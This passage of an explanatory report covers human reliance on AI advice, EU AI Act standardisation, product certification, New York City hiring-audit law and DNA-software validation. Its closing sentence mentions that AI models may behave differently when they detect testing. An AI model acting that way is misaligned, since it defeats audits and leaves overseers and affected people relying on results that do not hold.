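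But the maze explanations always exposed the error, and few real explanations do. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely help unless people can use them to verify the answer. A SHAP chart shows how many points each input added to an applicant's score, but nothing in it would reveal a wrong prediction. The officer also can't look up whether the applicant would have repaid.

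An explanation can also help by telling people something they didn't know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments. In one, participants tried to spot deceptive texts, a task most people find hard, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, participants judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations hardly helped because they contained little that people couldn't already see in the text.

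### Evidence instead of reasons

A system could show people the documents behind its answer so that they can check it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 non-experts, who each saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty figure. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen, then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the third got no explanation.

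Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. This gap is much wider than in the used-car experiment, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often participants accepted the verdicts. They said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

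This suggests that evidence is valuable, but not that it works better than reasons, because the study had no group without access to the documents. Warren and colleagues did find that explanations can take the place of checking. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. People who trusted the system more also used the documents less. Some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics, since the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

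For a loan officer, the equivalent evidence would be the applicant's payslips and bank statements. These can reveal a wrong input that a chart of SHAP values would not, such as the misrecorded bank balance in the earlier example, but they can't show whether the applicant would repay.

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and dozens of colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop trying to explain opaque models to users after the fact and have qualified experts verify the outputs instead. This approach suits tasks like fact-checking, where an expert can establish the answer, better than lending, where nobody can.

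### Confidence figures and prediction sets

People respond to confidence figures. In the fact-checking experiment, participants accepted 63% of verdicts with a certainty above 50%, and 47% of the others. The researchers had chosen the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally common at both levels, which made the certainty figure useless as a guide, but participants had no way of knowing this. A confidence figure influences people even when it is uninformative, so a provider that displays one should first check its calibration on cases like those the users will face.

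A conformal prediction set expresses uncertainty by listing more answers when the model is less sure. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested such sets in a preregistered randomised trial with members of the public (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). The three tasks were naming objects photographed from odd angles, identifying the emotion in online comments, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to, each with 10 or 20 possible answers. One group had no help, a second saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

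Participants shown conformal sets were more accurate in all three tasks than those always shown three answers. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. Participants could also tell from a set with one answer that the model was fairly sure, whereas the other lists had three answers for both easy and hard cases. Conformal sets didn't always make participants faster.

No group in the trial saw the model's best answer with a calibrated probability, so the trial can't show whether that is more useful than a prediction set. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), Hullman and colleagues point out that it is unclear how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty. They argue that the best way to use a set is "underdefined". A person who knows how bad each mistake would be can use a calibrated probability to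 work out what to do, but a set and its coverage rate don't contain enough information for that.

Suppose the lender earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €4,000 on a default, so that lending is profitable only if the risk of default is below 20%. If our applicant's score of 31% is calibrated, the officer can calculate that 100 loans to people with that score would lose €55,000 (69 × €1,000 − 31 × €4,000). In the earlier example of conformal prediction, everyone with a score between 25% and 75% got the same set, "repay or default", from which the officer can't calculate an expected profit or loss. An applicant with a score of 22% got the single answer "repay", although 100 loans to such people would lose €10,000. The 90% coverage rate doesn't help the officer notice this, because it is an average over all applicants and counts both kinds of mistake equally.

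Prediction sets are likely to be more useful when there are many possible answers. A doctor who sees that a skin condition could be any of three diseases knows what to test for next. When there are only two possible outcomes, a calibrated probability is better.

### Long answers and borrowed confidence

People judge a language model's answer partly by how it is written. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on this, including experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) with 301 participants. Longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who lengthens an explanation to make it more complete may therefore increase users' confidence without helping them recognize wrong answers.

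In a randomised experiment that Koch describes, participants' confidence in their own judgement also moved towards the confidence that the AI expressed, and the effect continued after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback on whether they had been right only partly reduced this effect. In another study, people solved logic problems from a law school admission test with a language model's help. They scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

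In a study of 249 people, those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" might make these users' decisions worse.

### Laypeople and experts

Most of this evidence comes from laypeople. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and two used people with experience in the field or with AI. The 2024 review of 106 experiments found no significant difference between types of participant. The 2026 analysis found that paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants, but this compares ways of recruiting people, not laypeople with experts.

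The few direct comparisons suggest that beginners gain more from detailed help and that people with more knowledge are better at catching errors. Mishra and colleagues review research in which more detailed output from medical imaging systems helped less experienced users most. In their own experiment, participants who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often.

The hotel and bird experiments also suggest this, since the result depends on a person's skill relative to the model. A specialist who is worse than the model at a task, like the people who judged hotel reviews, will probably lower its accuracy by overriding it. As models improve, this will apply to more specialists. Experience in lending doesn't guarantee an advantage over the model, because loan officers get slow and incomplete feedback on their decisions.

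### Designs that helped

Several changes to the screen or the working process have improved people's decisions, at least in some experiments:

- **Making people think first.** An interface can require users to commit to their own answer before they see the advice, or make them wait for it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, it also made people reject more right advice, and participants did best with the designs they liked less.
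- **Keeping evidence on the same screen.** When an earlier experiment offered links to outside sources, participants clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. Most people in the fact-checking experiment opened documents that were one click away on the same page, although the two experiments differed in other respects too.
- **Saying how reliable the advice is for this kind of case.** According to Mishra and colleagues, the designs that helped people distinguish right from wrong advice told them how likely it was to be correct, or where the system tended to fail. For the lender, this might be a note that the model has performed badly for self-employed applicants.
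- **Showing where the person and the model disagree.** Koch cites research in which explanations improved people's awareness of their own limits, and their decisions about what to delegate, by making the difference between their reasoning and the model's visible.
- **Dividing the work.** In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task than when both worked on the whole of it. An officer could verify the income and identity documents, for example, and leave the estimate of default risk to the model. This result is only a correlation, and the 2024 review had found just three experiments that tested such a division.

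Mishra and colleagues also suggest showing a model's separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement doesn't falsely reassure users. They haven't tested this, and it would help only if conflicts were a sign of error in that system. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends an easier first step, which is to have a sample of people do the task without explanations. The developer can then see what information the participants lack and choose an explanation that supplies it. A lender that did this with its loan officers should include cases it knows the model got wrong and count how many the officers catch.

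## Turning the requirements into industrial standards

The AI Act leaves most of the engineering detail open. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no threshold that a tester could check a credit model against. In EU product law, such details usually come from standards, technical documents that expert committees write and companies may choose to follow.

### From a legal duty to a standard

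The AI standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission and Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe roughly the same route:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal provisions to cover and sets a deadline.
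2. Experts who join through their national bodies write a draft in one of the committee's working groups. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't write the text.
3. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check Annex Z, which matches the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law.
4. In a public enquiry, the national bodies vote on the draft and collect comments. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).
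5. The working group deals with the comments, the national bodies vote again if necessary, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission compares the published text with the Act. If the two match, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation makes the document a harmonised standard with legal effect. A provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity* with the duties it covers, so an authority that suspects a breach has to prove one. Providers can use another method, but then they have to show it is good enough. The presumption matters a great deal in credit scoring because, under Article 43, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. If the refused applicant complains to an authority, the outcome may depend more on the wording of a standard than on that of the Act.

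In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a standard reads "the provider shall report the false positive rate for each group", a provider that leaves out the figures doesn't conform. With "should" instead, the provider can leave them out and keep the presumption of conformity.

The Commission's request covers ten areas, including datasets, transparency, accuracy and quality management. None deals with the explanation a lender owes an applicant under Article 86, so a lender can't point to a harmonised standard to show that its explanation is clear enough.

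### Processes, products and test methods

Standards for a smoke alarm could take three forms. A test-method standard describes how to fill a chamber with smoke and record when the alarm sounds. A product standard sets the smoke level at which the alarm must sound. A process standard requires the manufacturer to have procedures for testing alarms and handling complaints.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international process standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Certification against it covers the organisation, not any of its models. The Commission decided it did not fit the AI Act, because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the two and found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities.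 Organisations can also choose which of the standard's data management controls to apply. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting it as a European standard, but ETUC notes that they don't intend it to be harmonised under the Act.

EN 18286 is a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write it, expects it to bring "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). This may well happen, since a company with a working complaints procedure is more likely to find its mistakes. But the standard guarantees only the process, so a company could follow every procedure and still sell a biased model.

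Test-method standards for AI are also being drafted. One international draft, ISO/IEC 23282, covers how to choose, carry out and interpret accuracy tests for systems that process language, and a European draft does the same for computer vision. These standards make two providers' figures comparable but don't set a passing score. ISO and IEC members have voted on whether to start work on a standard for assessing an AI system's functional correctness, which would come closer to a product standard.

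### One standard in force

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025 (European Parliament research service, *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, 2026). Providers of high-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, with no harmonised standards to guide them. The lack of standards was one reason for Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the duties for uses such as credit scoring by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules now start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

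EN 18286 is the only standard to have completed the whole route. Its draft failed the public enquiry that closed in January 2026 because too few national bodies voted for it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC had agreed to publish AI drafts directly after a successful enquiry, but this one needed a second vote. That vote closed on June 11, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to July 12. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since October 14, 2026.

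The drafts that matter most for the four requirements are further behind:

| Draft | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development in July; German draft edition dated November |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | In development in July |

In February, a single draft covered transparency, logging and human oversight. According to Portail Qualité, the committee had split it into three by July, and the transparency draft had become prEN 18229-2. That number was previously assigned to a draft on accuracy and robustness, which no longer appears in the July list of major projects. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency draft as containing both requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market.

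National bodies normally publish a draft edition when the public enquiry opens, so the enquiry on the bias draft has probably begun. The dataset draft was on the same timetable in February, but there is no similar sign that its enquiry has opened. EN 18286 took eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to citation. If the enquiry on the bias draft closes in early 2027 and the remaining steps take as long, the Commission would cite that standard in the autumn, only weeks before the duties for credit scoring begin. That would be too late for a provider to start collecting data by group.

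As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as large language models. It refers their developers to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### Why AI is hard to standardise

A standard test is useful only if independent laboratories get the same result. Bisconti and Galisai point out that an AI system may give different outputs for the same input, and that fixing its random settings in the laboratory often fails to reproduce real operating conditions. They propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. Laboratories would first measure a system under fixed settings, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results change.

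The standard then has to specify how much variation is acceptable. Suppose two laboratories each test the same model on 1,000 randomly chosen loan files and find error rates of 12% and 14%. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 3 points, so the results don't conflict. But if the limit is 13%, the model passes in one laboratory and fails in the other. The standard has to settle such cases in advance by specifying how many files to test and how to treat the margin of error.

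Providers also depend on data that other organisations collected. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard requiring full control over this data would block legitimate development, while one without data requirements couldn't ensure trustworthy behaviour. They want the amount of evidence required to depend on the risk. Tests of AI are also immature. Small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance, and a single score reveals little about a language model that can use other software. Bisconti and Galisai therefore favour families of tests, including attacks by teams independent of the developers. A fixed list of questions would be easier to standardise, but developers could train their models to pass it.

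Unlike a smoke alarm, which a manufacturer can sell unchanged for years, a lender's model may be refitted by its supplier every few months. Repeating the full assessment each time could be too expensive, so Bisconti and Galisai want providers to write down in advance which changes will require a new one.

Even with perfect tests, one passing score wouldn't suit every use. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards that would define the test methods, documents and duties for all AI systems, and *sector profiles* that would add the thresholds. For a hospital system that helps decide which patients to see first, a profile could set the minimum share of ill patients it must detect and require calibrated confidence figures in specified demographic groups. A profile for rail transport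 could use the same tests with different limits.

This division of labour is sensible and lets laboratories reuse their tools and skills. But Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge a risk that the sector's regulator and the AI regulator will each assume the other is checking a particular point. A more immediate problem is that somebody has to write the profiles, and the July list of JTC 21's major projects has none for credit or medicine. Until a credit profile exists, the software company can choose its own limit. Bisconti writes as a participant in this work, since StandICT.eu lists him among the experts working on the transparency draft.

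### Which requirements can become pass-or-fail clauses

A "shall" clause works as a pass-or-fail test if two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. The four requirements meet this condition to different degrees.

A standard can specify much of a data record in terms an assessor can check. It can require the provider to list every cleaning step, count each group before and after, and show that rerunning the steps on the raw data reproduces the same hash. An assessor can also check whether any test cases appear in the training data. "Sufficiently representative" data is harder to specify. A standard might require each group's share of the training data to be within 5 percentage points of its share among the people the system will assess. In the earlier example, deleting incomplete rows cut group B's share from 20% to 15.6%. If group B makes up 20% of applicants, the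 data would pass, even though the group lost 30% of its records. The provider can document its reasons for deleting the rows, but someone still has to judge whether those reasons were good.

A system can fail a bias test only if the test has a specified measure and a limit. A general standard can hardly specify one measure for all uses, since the right choice depends on how the deployer uses the score. But it can require providers to report group sizes and confidence intervals, and it can prevent them from benefiting from small samples by limiting the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap between groups, rather than the measured gap. A provider that tests only 50 people might measure a small gap by luck, but to meet a limit on the upper end, it has to test enough people to show that the gap is small.

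Uncertainty estimates are the easiest requirement to put into numbers. Bisconti and Galisai suggest requiring calibration curves, with the bins and any temperature setting used to produce them, and confidence intervals for measures that affect safety. A standard could also set a minimum coverage for prediction sets, but it would have to allow for sampling variation. If a system's true coverage is exactly 90% and a laboratory tests it on 1,000 new cases, the result will fall below 90% about half the time. A fair clause might accept any result above about 88.4%, since such a system would score lower only about one time in 20. The minimum would also have to apply to average coverage, not to each individual, because of the theorem by Barber and colleagues.

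Parts of an explanation can also be tested. A standard could require the provider to run every counterfactual through the model before sending it, to fix in advance the rule for choosing among counterfactuals, and to state the range within which the advice holds. Where decisions follow fixed rules, software can check whether the refusal letter covers every independent reason for the refusal. Feature attributions have no agreed minimum for faithfulness, so a standard can do little more than require the provider to document the method, the reference group and the known limits.

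A standard could test whether laypeople understand an explanation, as the EU already does for the leaflets in medicine packs. Under the Commission's readability guideline, 90% of test readers should find a given piece of information, and 90% of those should show that they understand it, which in practice means 16 out of 20 people. A standard for loan refusal letters could use a similar test and ask readers which change would get the loan approved. Passing it would give a population guarantee about readers, though any one applicant could still misunderstand the letter.

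### Certifying the product

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has gone further than the management standards and tests the AI system itself. It has been developing its scheme since 2019, in cooperation with researchers such as those at the machine learning institute of Johannes Kepler University Linz. The white paper *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025) sets out the scheme's audit catalogue, which covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional part rests on a statistical test within a defined domain of use. For the lender's model, it might work like this:

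1. The provider defines the domain precisely enough for someone to draw a random sample from it. "Consumer credit" is too vague. "Applications for unsecured loans of up to €20,000 from adults living in Austria" is much better.
2. The provider and the auditor set minimum performance requirements according to the harm that errors would cause. Suppose the model may be wrong about at most 15% of cases.
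3. The auditor tests the model on an independent random sample from the domain. The model passes only if the result shows, with a chosen level of confidence, that it meets the minimum.

Sample size affects the verdict. If the model is wrong about 130 of 1,000 cases, the measured error rate is 13%, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 14.8%, so the model passes. If it is wrong about 65 of 500 cases, the measured rate is still 13%, but the upper bound rises to about 15.5%, so it fails. Stricter limits require many more cases. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of cases, the auditor needs 299 cases with no failures. For a limit of 0.1%, the auditor needs nearly 3,000.

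TÜV Austria's scheme is the strongest case for certifying AI products, because its certificate is evidence of how a system performs and under what conditions, which a management certificate does not provide. The scheme also sets thresholds for each application, which answers the objection that they differ by sector. *Functional Trustworthiness of AI Systems by Statistically Valid Testing* (2023), by Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter, who helped to develop the scheme, argues that statistically valid testing should be the mandatory core of conformity assessment. It criticises both the draft AI Act and the work at CEN and CENELEC for treating real functional guarantees as unrealistic. TÜV Austria sells audits, so it would gain from such a rule, but the statistical reasoning is standard. Its audits found basic mistakes, including test data that had leaked into training, badly defined domains and a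 lack of checks for distribution shift.

The approach is hard to apply to lending, because a random sample of applications must include people whom the lender would refuse, and no repayment records exist for them. The lender could create some by lending to a random selection of these people, but with the earlier figures, 100 loans to people with our applicant's score would lose €55,000. Without such an experiment, the auditor can test the model only on people like those the lender already accepts. For a general-purpose language model, the auditor cannot even draw a random sample, because no one can define the full range of requests. A deployer would have to define a narrower task, such as extracting incomes from payslips, and have the model tested on that.

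Even a valid certificate gives only a population guarantee, for one version of the system in one domain. It also carries no presumption of conformity, because TÜV Austria's catalogue is a private scheme, not a harmonised standard.

### Who should choose the limits

A limit on false refusals determines how many creditworthy applicants a lender may refuse in order to avoid defaults. Critics object that committees make such choices in private. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission in 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission had replied that it could not share the minutes widely "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons".

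The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry. In a later letter to the Commission's president, Anjinho acknowledged that a detailed reply in February 2026 had clarified several aspects of the Commission's oversight. But Anjinho was not fully satisfied and asked the Commission to be more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated November 27.

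The public enquiry partly addresses the critics' concerns. It lets outsiders comment, and the rejection of the first EN 18286 draft shows that national bodies don't simply approve what the committee sends them. But experts settle the structure and scope of the text before the enquiry opens, including limits such as the bias draft's restriction to unintended bias. Privacy may justify withholding some names from the minutes, but it is a weak reason for hiding which companies and organisations the experts work for.

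People also have to pay to read finished standards such as EN 18286. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case mainly about toy safety, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission had to give the public access to the ones at issue. An applicant should be able to find out what "appropriate" accuracy means without paying.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the delay, calling the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and arguing that Brussels only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas digital rights groups object that the amendments weaken its safeguards. The new dates did leave the vague terms in Articles 13 and 15 unchanged. Extra time was still a reasonable response to missing standards, provided that the committee uses it to set usable limits. The one standard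 finished so far, on quality management, does not set any.

On October 7, 2026, the Commission proposed reforming the whole standards system to speed up the work and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Faster drafting could make the first problem worse, because consumer groups and trade unions have fewer staff to read long technical drafts at short notice.

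The Act also allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and these would carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. The Ombudsman has asked whether the Commission would use them to replace deficient standards. The Commission has less engineering expertise than the committee, so it would make most sense for engineers to keep writing the test methods while public authorities set the limits on harm. The Commission could then set the largest acceptable gap in false refusals between groups, and would have to defend that number in public.

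## What compulsory audits have delivered

A public limit on false refusals would help applicants only if someone reliably checked that lenders kept to it. Two American testing requirements give some idea of how well such checks work. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and crime laboratories must test DNA software before using it in criminal cases.

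### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to software that scores, ranks or screens people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Breaking the law can cost $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

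The auditor compares selection rates across sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, using the ratio described earlier, which the law calls the impact ratio. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although general anti-discrimination law would still apply. The law is meant to work mainly through publicity, with applicants avoiding biased employers and employers then buying fairer tools. For this to work, applicants have to find the audits and know how to interpret a missing one.

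### What a missing audit means

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

This doesn't show that the other 253 broke the law. A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its tool fits this description. Two companies could therefore use the same software, and only the one that gave the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

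Outsiders don't know how many of the 267 employers needed an audit. The compliance rate was 100% if only the 14 that posted audits needed one, but 7% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no posted audit might not use a tool that the law covers, might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding an unfavourable result. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

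A regulator could ask employers how they use their tools, but enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has depended on complaints. Applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks, the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's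 staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

The department has since promised to look for violations more actively, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*. Another law firm's alert, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a new commissioner with a bigger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, and names algorithmic decision-making as an early priority. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. If the department can use them to find out how much weight employers give to a tool's scores, it could establish who needs an audit. Outsiders can't establish this by searching websites.

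### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, the warning level under the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in 13 reports. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Wright's reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and were spread randomly across reports, about half of the reports would still contain at least one.

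The published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers have a reason to hide low ratios, because anyone suing them for discrimination could use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence. If each day counts as one violation, the fine for hiding an audit is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

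Missing data can also change the result. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If that group has n known applicants, s of whom advanced, and there are x unknown applicants, its true selection rate lies between

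s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, the published ratio for women would be 0.9. If another 40 applicants didn't state their sex and all of them were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 (none of them advanced) to 1.21 (all of them did). On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

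Some audits used little data from the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit based mostly on other companies' applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use "test data", as 16% of the reports did. In some cases the test data were randomly generated scores, which will show roughly equal treatment of all groups however biased the tool is.

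For tools that give scores, the median is often the wrong place to measure, and an auditor who follows the rules exactly could miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

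### Software for mixed DNA samples

It is much easier to test DNA software than a hiring or lending model, because a laboratory can mix DNA from people it knows and so have the right answer for every test. The software is for samples such as a swab from a shoe, which may contain DNA from several people. It compares the sample with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA results | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA results | an unknown person contributed instead)

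A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed DNA to the sample than if they didn't. It doesn't mean that the suspect is 1,000 times as likely to be guilty as innocent. A ratio above 1 for someone who didn't contribute is a false positive. The ratio also depends on the analyst, who first has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample.

STRmix is one of the two leading programs. Its developers say that 91 American laboratories use it and that it has featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. Before using such software in casework, each laboratory must do its own validation study, mainly to establish which kinds of sample the software is reliable for, such as mixtures of up to four people with at least a certain amount of DNA. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard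 for these studies. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, to evaluate the settings that analysts choose, and to test samples that represent their casework.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined whether a study could meet these requirements and still defeat their purpose. They took the only five reports in a public repository, all on STRmix, from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Florida and Maryland. They listed everything that the standard says laboratories "shall" do, read each requirement as leniently as its wording allowed, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five reports could count as compliant. The standard doesn't state its goals explicitly, so the researchers inferred them from its text and its factsheet. Measured against these goals, the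 reports fell short at every stage:

- **Who was tested.** The Florida and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case wouldn't know. When New York's laboratory used analysts' estimates, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software wrongly excluded some true contributors.
- **What counted as acceptable.** In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked as many as 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample and missed as many as 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not stated beforehand what rates it would accept.
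- **How much was tested.** Maryland tested precision, meaning how much the answer varies between runs, on a single four-person sample. New York used eight samples with two to five contributors. Neither explained why its number was enough.
- **What followed from errors.** None of the laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample. One of New York's reports described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The other said that trained analysts would recognise certain errors and correct them, but hadn't tested whether they could.

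There are probably about 100 such reports in the United States, so these five may not be typical. Three are older than the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. An official inspector might also read the requirements more strictly. The study is therefore better evidence about what ASB 018 permits than about how most laboratories behave. But a judge who hears that a laboratory complied with the standard may assume that it did much more than the standard requires. In one federal case, *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

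### Why compliant audits fall short

Much of the problem comes from the wording of ASB 018. A laboratory can "address" precision with one sample, and can "consider" the effect of assuming the wrong number of contributors without measuring how many more errors this causes. The standard also omits steps that its other requirements depend on. For example, laboratories must test samples that represent their casework but don't have to record what their casework includes, so nobody can check whether the samples represent it.

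Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum they must do, and any steps that must come first. For DNA software, a clause might require a laboratory's own analysts to estimate the number of contributors. It might also require the laboratory to set maximum error rates before testing and to stop using the software on any type of sample that exceeds them. The European committee should make its bias and data standards just as specific, because a provider that satisfies even a vague clause in a harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity.

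Auditors also depend on the organisations they audit. Local Law 144 bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so one known for severe reports could lose business to a more lenient one. Gerchick and colleagues mention an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Some of the DNA studies were even less independent. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, ESR, the organisation behind STRmix, submitted the summary and data files.

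Even an honest auditor may not have enough access to judge a tool. Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for audits, but most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's model or training data. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules leave questions of how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it to the auditor or a future standard. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, distinguish three levels of access. Outside researchers can usually only try inputs and observe outputs, trusted third parties may also see documents and test procedures, and a company's own staff can examine everything.

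Internal auditors have the most access but lack independence. Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. They add that developers often treat documentation as optional, so an outside auditor may find no record of how staff prepared the data. The same lack of independence affects credit scoring in the EU, where providers assess their own systems.

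An audit also describes a system on a particular date. If a vendor retrains its hiring model a month after the yearly audit, the employer can display the old results for another 11 months. AI models may also behave differently when they detect they are being tested, so good audit results may not hold in ordinary use.

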